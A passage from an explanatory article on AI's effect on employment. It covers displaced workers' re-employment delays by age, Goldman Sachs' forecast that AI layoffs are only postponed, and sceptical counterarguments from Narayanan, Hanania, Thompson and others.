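Lichtenberg reports that workers who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier waves of technology, in which displaced workers' earnings lagged for a decade. The one-year figure probably rests on a small group, because the survey took place in January 2026, when few of the people who had lost jobs in 2025 had been out of work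 for a full year.

Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and the jobs they found were AI-exposed as well. For example, a claims clerk who becomes a billing clerk could lose the new job to the same technology.

For workers under 35, the delay was about three weeks, and they went through fewer temporary jobs on the way. Mei found this encouraging, given the worry about recent graduates. It is consistent with the ADP results because the survey includes only people who had a job to lose, while the harm to young people in the ADP data comes from jobs they never got. Young workers may recover from an AI layoff fairly easily and still find it hard to start a career.

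Goldman's April study of four decades of individual records suggests that being displaced early in a career does lasting harm. Lichtenberg reports that people displaced by technology between the ages of 25 and 35 were less likely to be married at any given age and built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. Those who took vocational or technical training within three years were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again.

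The recent job searches all took place in a growing economy. In the April study, workers who lost jobs to technology took longer to find work than other displaced workers, and a recession widened that gap by about three weeks. If the same is true of AI, the present gap of about a month would grow to about seven weeks. Other displaced workers would also take longer to find jobs in a recession, so the total search time for workers displaced by AI would rise by more than three weeks.

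The job market has already become harder for people who lose their jobs. The same government survey counted 7.4 million displaced workers in 2023–25, up from 6.3 million in 2021–23. Among those who had held a full-time job for at least three years and found another full-time job, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62%. These figures include jobs lost for any reason, and employers were hiring unusually quickly in 2021 and 2022, so much of the change probably has nothing to do with AI.

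### Whether the layoffs are only delayed

In its 2027 outlook, published in November, Goldman acknowledged that 2026 had begun with fears of "a looming AI-driven layoff wave" and that layoffs had stayed historically low. It expects the economy to grow by 2.4% and the low-hire, low-fire job market to last one more year before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact.

Sceptics think AI may not cause a wave of job losses at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology". Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich. The filling is the core task, which is shrinking as AI does more of it, and the bun is the work of supervising and checking the results, which is growing. He expects AI to change mental work the way cranes changed construction, where people still put up skyscrapers but no longer carry the steel.

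The political writer Richard Hanania points out that the wider economy has not visibly changed. Global growth averaged 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 3.2% in the 2010s. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, unemployment is 4.0%. Hanania also lists eight reasons why a manager might keep staff whose work AI could do, including having "someone to share blame with if things go wrong", having people to boss around and not wanting to feel like a bad person.

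Hanania's list can fit Goldman's account. A manager can keep people for companionship or office politics while profits are good, but may have to let them go when sales fall, as the company in the earlier example bought software in the boom and cut its clerks in the slump. Narayanan's argument is more damaging to Goldman's account. If checking AI's work takes up the time that AI saves, companies have no surplus staff to dismiss, and a recession would bring only the usual layoffs.

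Goldman responds that routine jobs also held up in earlier expansions and then disappeared when the economy turned down, so Briggs interprets the current low layoffs as the normal first stage of displacement. Low layoffs in a growing economy are consistent with Goldman's prediction, but they are equally consistent with AI never displacing many people.

Thompson gives a third reason for doubt in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Impact the Labor Market*, the transcript of the June podcast. He says AI can replace a worker only once it can do the task, has access to the right information, and costs less than the worker. A medical receptionist's job, for example, is harder to automate than it looks because the software needs patients' private records. Meeting each condition takes time, so he expects adoption to lag well behind what AI can do, with large businesses automating before small ones. He compares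 the effect on workers to a rising tide rather than a crashing wave, because people can see it coming and move. On the same podcast, Acemoglu expected slightly more layoffs or slower hiring in 2027 in jobs where AI can replace some tasks. Goldman forecasts neither a recession nor much displacement that year.
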